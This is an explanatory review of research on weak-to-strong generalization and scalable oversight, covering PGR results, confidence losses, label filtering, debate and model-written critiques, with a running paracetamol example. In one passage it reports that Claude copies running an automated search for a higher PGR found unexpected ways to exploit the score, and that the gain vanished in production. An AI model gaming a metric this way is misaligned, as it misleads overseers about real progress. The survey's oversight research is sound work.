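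Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea on facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated writer knew 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model fine-tuned on the work of 100 such writers answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. The method can work with writers who know so little because their false answers are spread over many alternatives, so the true answer is still the most common. If each question had only two possible answers and writers were right 20 per cent of the time, the false answer would be more common.

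Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, but point out that a model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For example, suppose a pharmacist and a tenancy lawyer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's, which averages 70 per cent. If each writes half the answers in both fields, a model that imitates the mixture is also right 70 per cent of the time. If each writes 80 per cent of the answers in their own field, the model is right 82 per cent of the time, even without low-temperature sampling.

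People who post online choose their own subjects, so web text probably has some of this advantage. A developer that assigns questions to annotators can lose it. Gemini's raters, for example, lost one simple way to stay within their own field when they were told not to skip specialised prompts.

### Drawing on what the model already knows

A large model may have learned from many medicine leaflets in pre-training. If so, lay annotators don't need to teach it that cold remedies can contain paracetamol. Their labels only need to show that the task is to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The model may then apply its own knowledge to cases the annotators got wrong.

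Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's performance.

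Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the weak supervisor answered 83.8 per cent of questions correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions. The student scored 88.1 per cent and the ceiling model 93.4 per cent. The student therefore gained 4.3 of a possible 9.6 points, a PGR of 45 per cent. A PGR of zero means the student only matches its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

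Burns and colleagues found that students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering common-sense questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Passing the labels through a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the last, helped in chess but made little or no difference elsewhere.

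Students did worst at predicting the preference labels used for ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to the training of assistants. They usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent. Further training on the text of the answers, without preference labels, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Part of the problem is that a student model trained for long enough learns its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training at the best point would have helped, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that point.

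Burns and colleagues therefore tried a confidence loss, which replaces the supervisor's label with a blend of that label and the student's own verdict. Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.3 probability that the friendly paracetamol answer is unsafe, while the student gives 0.8. The method rounds the student's verdict up to 1. With equal weights, the new target is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65

Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3, and so towards calling the answer safe, while the blended target keeps it on the "unsafe" side. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. However, it preserves the student's confident mistakes as well as its correct answers.

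### Choosing which weak labels to use

Later methods are designed to identify when the student should rely on the supervisor's labels. Lang and colleagues use a different set of questions, with correct labels, to train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. When the estimate exceeds 0.8, they train the student on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

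The table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student in per cent. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Test and weak supervisor | Supervisor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
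| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |

The selective method performed best in every row, but it still left most of the gap open on BoolQ. When GPT-2 was the supervisor, the confidence loss and two other methods that Lang and colleagues tried produced students that performed worse than GPT-2.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) assess the supervisor instead of the student. A small network takes the weak supervisor's hidden state (the numbers inside the model as it finishes an answer) and estimates how likely that answer is to be right. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. The researchers trained this filter on one broad exam with known answers and used it on five other multiple-choice tests, where 98 per cent of the answers it kept were correct.

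The filtered labels were compared with an equal number of correct ones for eight pairs of supervisor and student. Five pairs showed no statistically significant difference, and in one the filtered labels gave better results. The filter worked less well when the format of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

These results are better evidence of how good the filter is than of how much a weak supervisor can teach. In one pair, the supervisor scored 52.6 per cent and the untrained student 79.4 per cent. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's score to 86.0, on filtered ones to 87.1 and on correct ones to 87.0. By the PGR formula, the student had already recovered 78 per cent of the gap before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score, so their recovery figures aren't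 comparable with PGR.

A developer can't read a lay annotator's hidden state, so this filter would need another source of evidence about each label to work on people. The selective method could work on people as it is, because it examines only the student. Both methods need some questions with correct answers, though these can come from a related task.

The largest reported PGR comes from an automated search. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23 per cent on a chat dataset, with small models as supervisor and student. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97 per cent. Anthropic reports in a technical post that the copies also found unexpected ways to exploit the score.

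The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Claude's gain vanished in production. This is a real risk when a search optimizes one score for hundreds of hours. Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) also requires correct labels, which a developer who depends on non-experts may not have.

### When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

How much a student can gain depends on what kind of mistakes its supervisor makes, as well as how many. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but was barely more accurate than them when the errors came from a simpler classifier that the student could reproduce exactly.

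Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this observation into a theory. For the main kind of student they study, with one supervisor,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where A is the error the student would have with perfect labels, and all errors are average squared errors. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6. Those totals would arise if A were 2 and the supervisor's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 3, well below the supervisor's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 6, and it would have been better to use the supervisor directly. A consistent misconception, such as the belief that products with different names contain different medicines,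 is the kind of error that a student can easily represent.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to determine which supervisor is more useful. They construct two situations in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. In one, the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8, and in the other 3/8. The two situations can only be told apart with correct labels. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, so a large student doesn't necessarily require more labels.

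This theory covers learners whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, but not the full fine-tuning of a language model. Still, it suggests that developers could train a small model on each group's labels and compare the models on verified answers, instead of checking only the annotators.

Collecting more weak labels may not help either. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that a pre-trained model has several ways of answering and that good training changes only how often it uses each. They prove that training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the desired behaviour, even with unlimited data. The same is true of label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples, writes new answers in light of them, and then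 trains on those answers.

Suppose a model can answer like a pharmacist or like a cheerful forum poster, and the developer wants only the pharmacist's style. The lay annotators' examples contain traces of both. If the model treats those examples as a request for the forum style 20 per cent of the time, a fifth of the refined answers will be in that style, however many answers the developer collects. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that can remove the bias mathematically, but they call it idealised and say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

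This is consistent with the more encouraging experiments, because a student can outperform its supervisor and still fall short of the target. Uzunoğlu and colleagues matched correct labels in some tests, but their filter also used correct answers from a related exam, which showed when the supervisor tended to be wrong.

A student can also do worse than its supervisor when the supervisor labels unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student trained on those labels did worse than the classifier. The researchers compare the classifier to a radiologist who misreads scans from a different type of machine.

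One proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. Training starts with only the examples on which all the supervisors agree. In most cases, the best supervisor ended up with the highest weight, even though RAVEN had no correct labels to identify it. But if every annotator thinks the sachet is safe, that question will be among the first examples the student learns.

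### How well does a small model stand in for a person?

All the weak supervisors in these experiments were models. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier for a student to imitate, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing. If people often write online that two differently named medicines are safe together, a large model has probably learned to predict that opinion. A few labels from non-experts might then teach the student to answer as a non-expert would. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but with human supervisors they could copy more.

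The experiments may also be too easy. Human writing in the pre-training data probably contains the answers to many of the test questions, or to very similar ones. A student model can recover such knowledge more easily than something no person has written down. This worry applies mainly to future models that surpass human experts. It matters less for a topic like cold remedies, since leaflets list their ingredients.

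People may be better supervisors than small models in one respect, because they can know things the student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains partly to such complementary knowledge. In its example, a student that is right 60 per cent of the time reaches 75 per cent by learning from a supervisor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right on 88 per cent of the questions, so there is room to improve on both. A lay annotator who has nursed a sick child or dealt with a landlord could add more to a large model's knowledge than a smaller model trained on similar text could.

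In the most relevant test, Burns and colleagues trained reward models, treating people's preference labels as the correct answers and a small model's predictions as the weak labels. A student with a PGR of 100 per cent would have matched a model trained on the human labels, including any errors in them. The result therefore doesn't show whether a reward model can become better than human annotators.

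Researchers could test this directly by using people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting labels from third graders, who are about eight or nine years old. For an assistant, researchers could train a model on lay annotators' labels of medical answers, then use verified cases to check whether the model is more accurate than the annotators.

### Helping annotators to judge

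A developer can also try to improve the labels by giving annotators help from a model. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. One way to test them is "sandwiching", in which non-experts get some form of help in supervising a model, and researchers judge the results against experts' answers.

A model can help by writing a critique that points out faults in an answer. For example, our lay annotator might read in a critique that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, which she can then look up. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues reported that people who saw model-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries.

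McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in code review in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and for naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

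In a debate, two models or people argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less decides between them. Researchers hope that each side will expose the other's errors. The first tests with people were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage became more accurate when they were shown relevant extracts from it, but not when they were shown the arguments.

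Longer debates have worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters who could show the judge quotations from a story the judge could not otherwise see. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help.

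The judges in these experiments were non-experts only because they hadn't read the story. A debater could prove a point by quoting the story, and the judge could trust the quotation. Points that depend on expertise in medicine or law are harder to prove with a quotation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat direct answering on questions about a hidden text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

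*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, examines something closer to ordinary non-expert judgement. People assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, either after a debate between two models or after a conversation with one. Debate made their verdicts 4 to 10 per cent more accurate, depending on the topic. It also helped people who began with sceptical views, though less than it helped those who began with mainstream ones.

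What an assistant shows people can matter as much as whether it is accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in model-written text. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. They were better at deciding when to trust it when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the earlier finding that extracts from a passage helped judges but arguments about it didn't.

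For the paracetamol question, a developer would therefore help the annotator more by showing them the sachet's list of ingredients than a model's opinion that the answer is unsafe. Fluent arguments are especially risky if the model writing them has learned from human approval, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF made the arguments for those answers more convincing. These studies measured people's verdicts but didn't train assistants on them, so it is still unknown how much a finished assistant would benefit.
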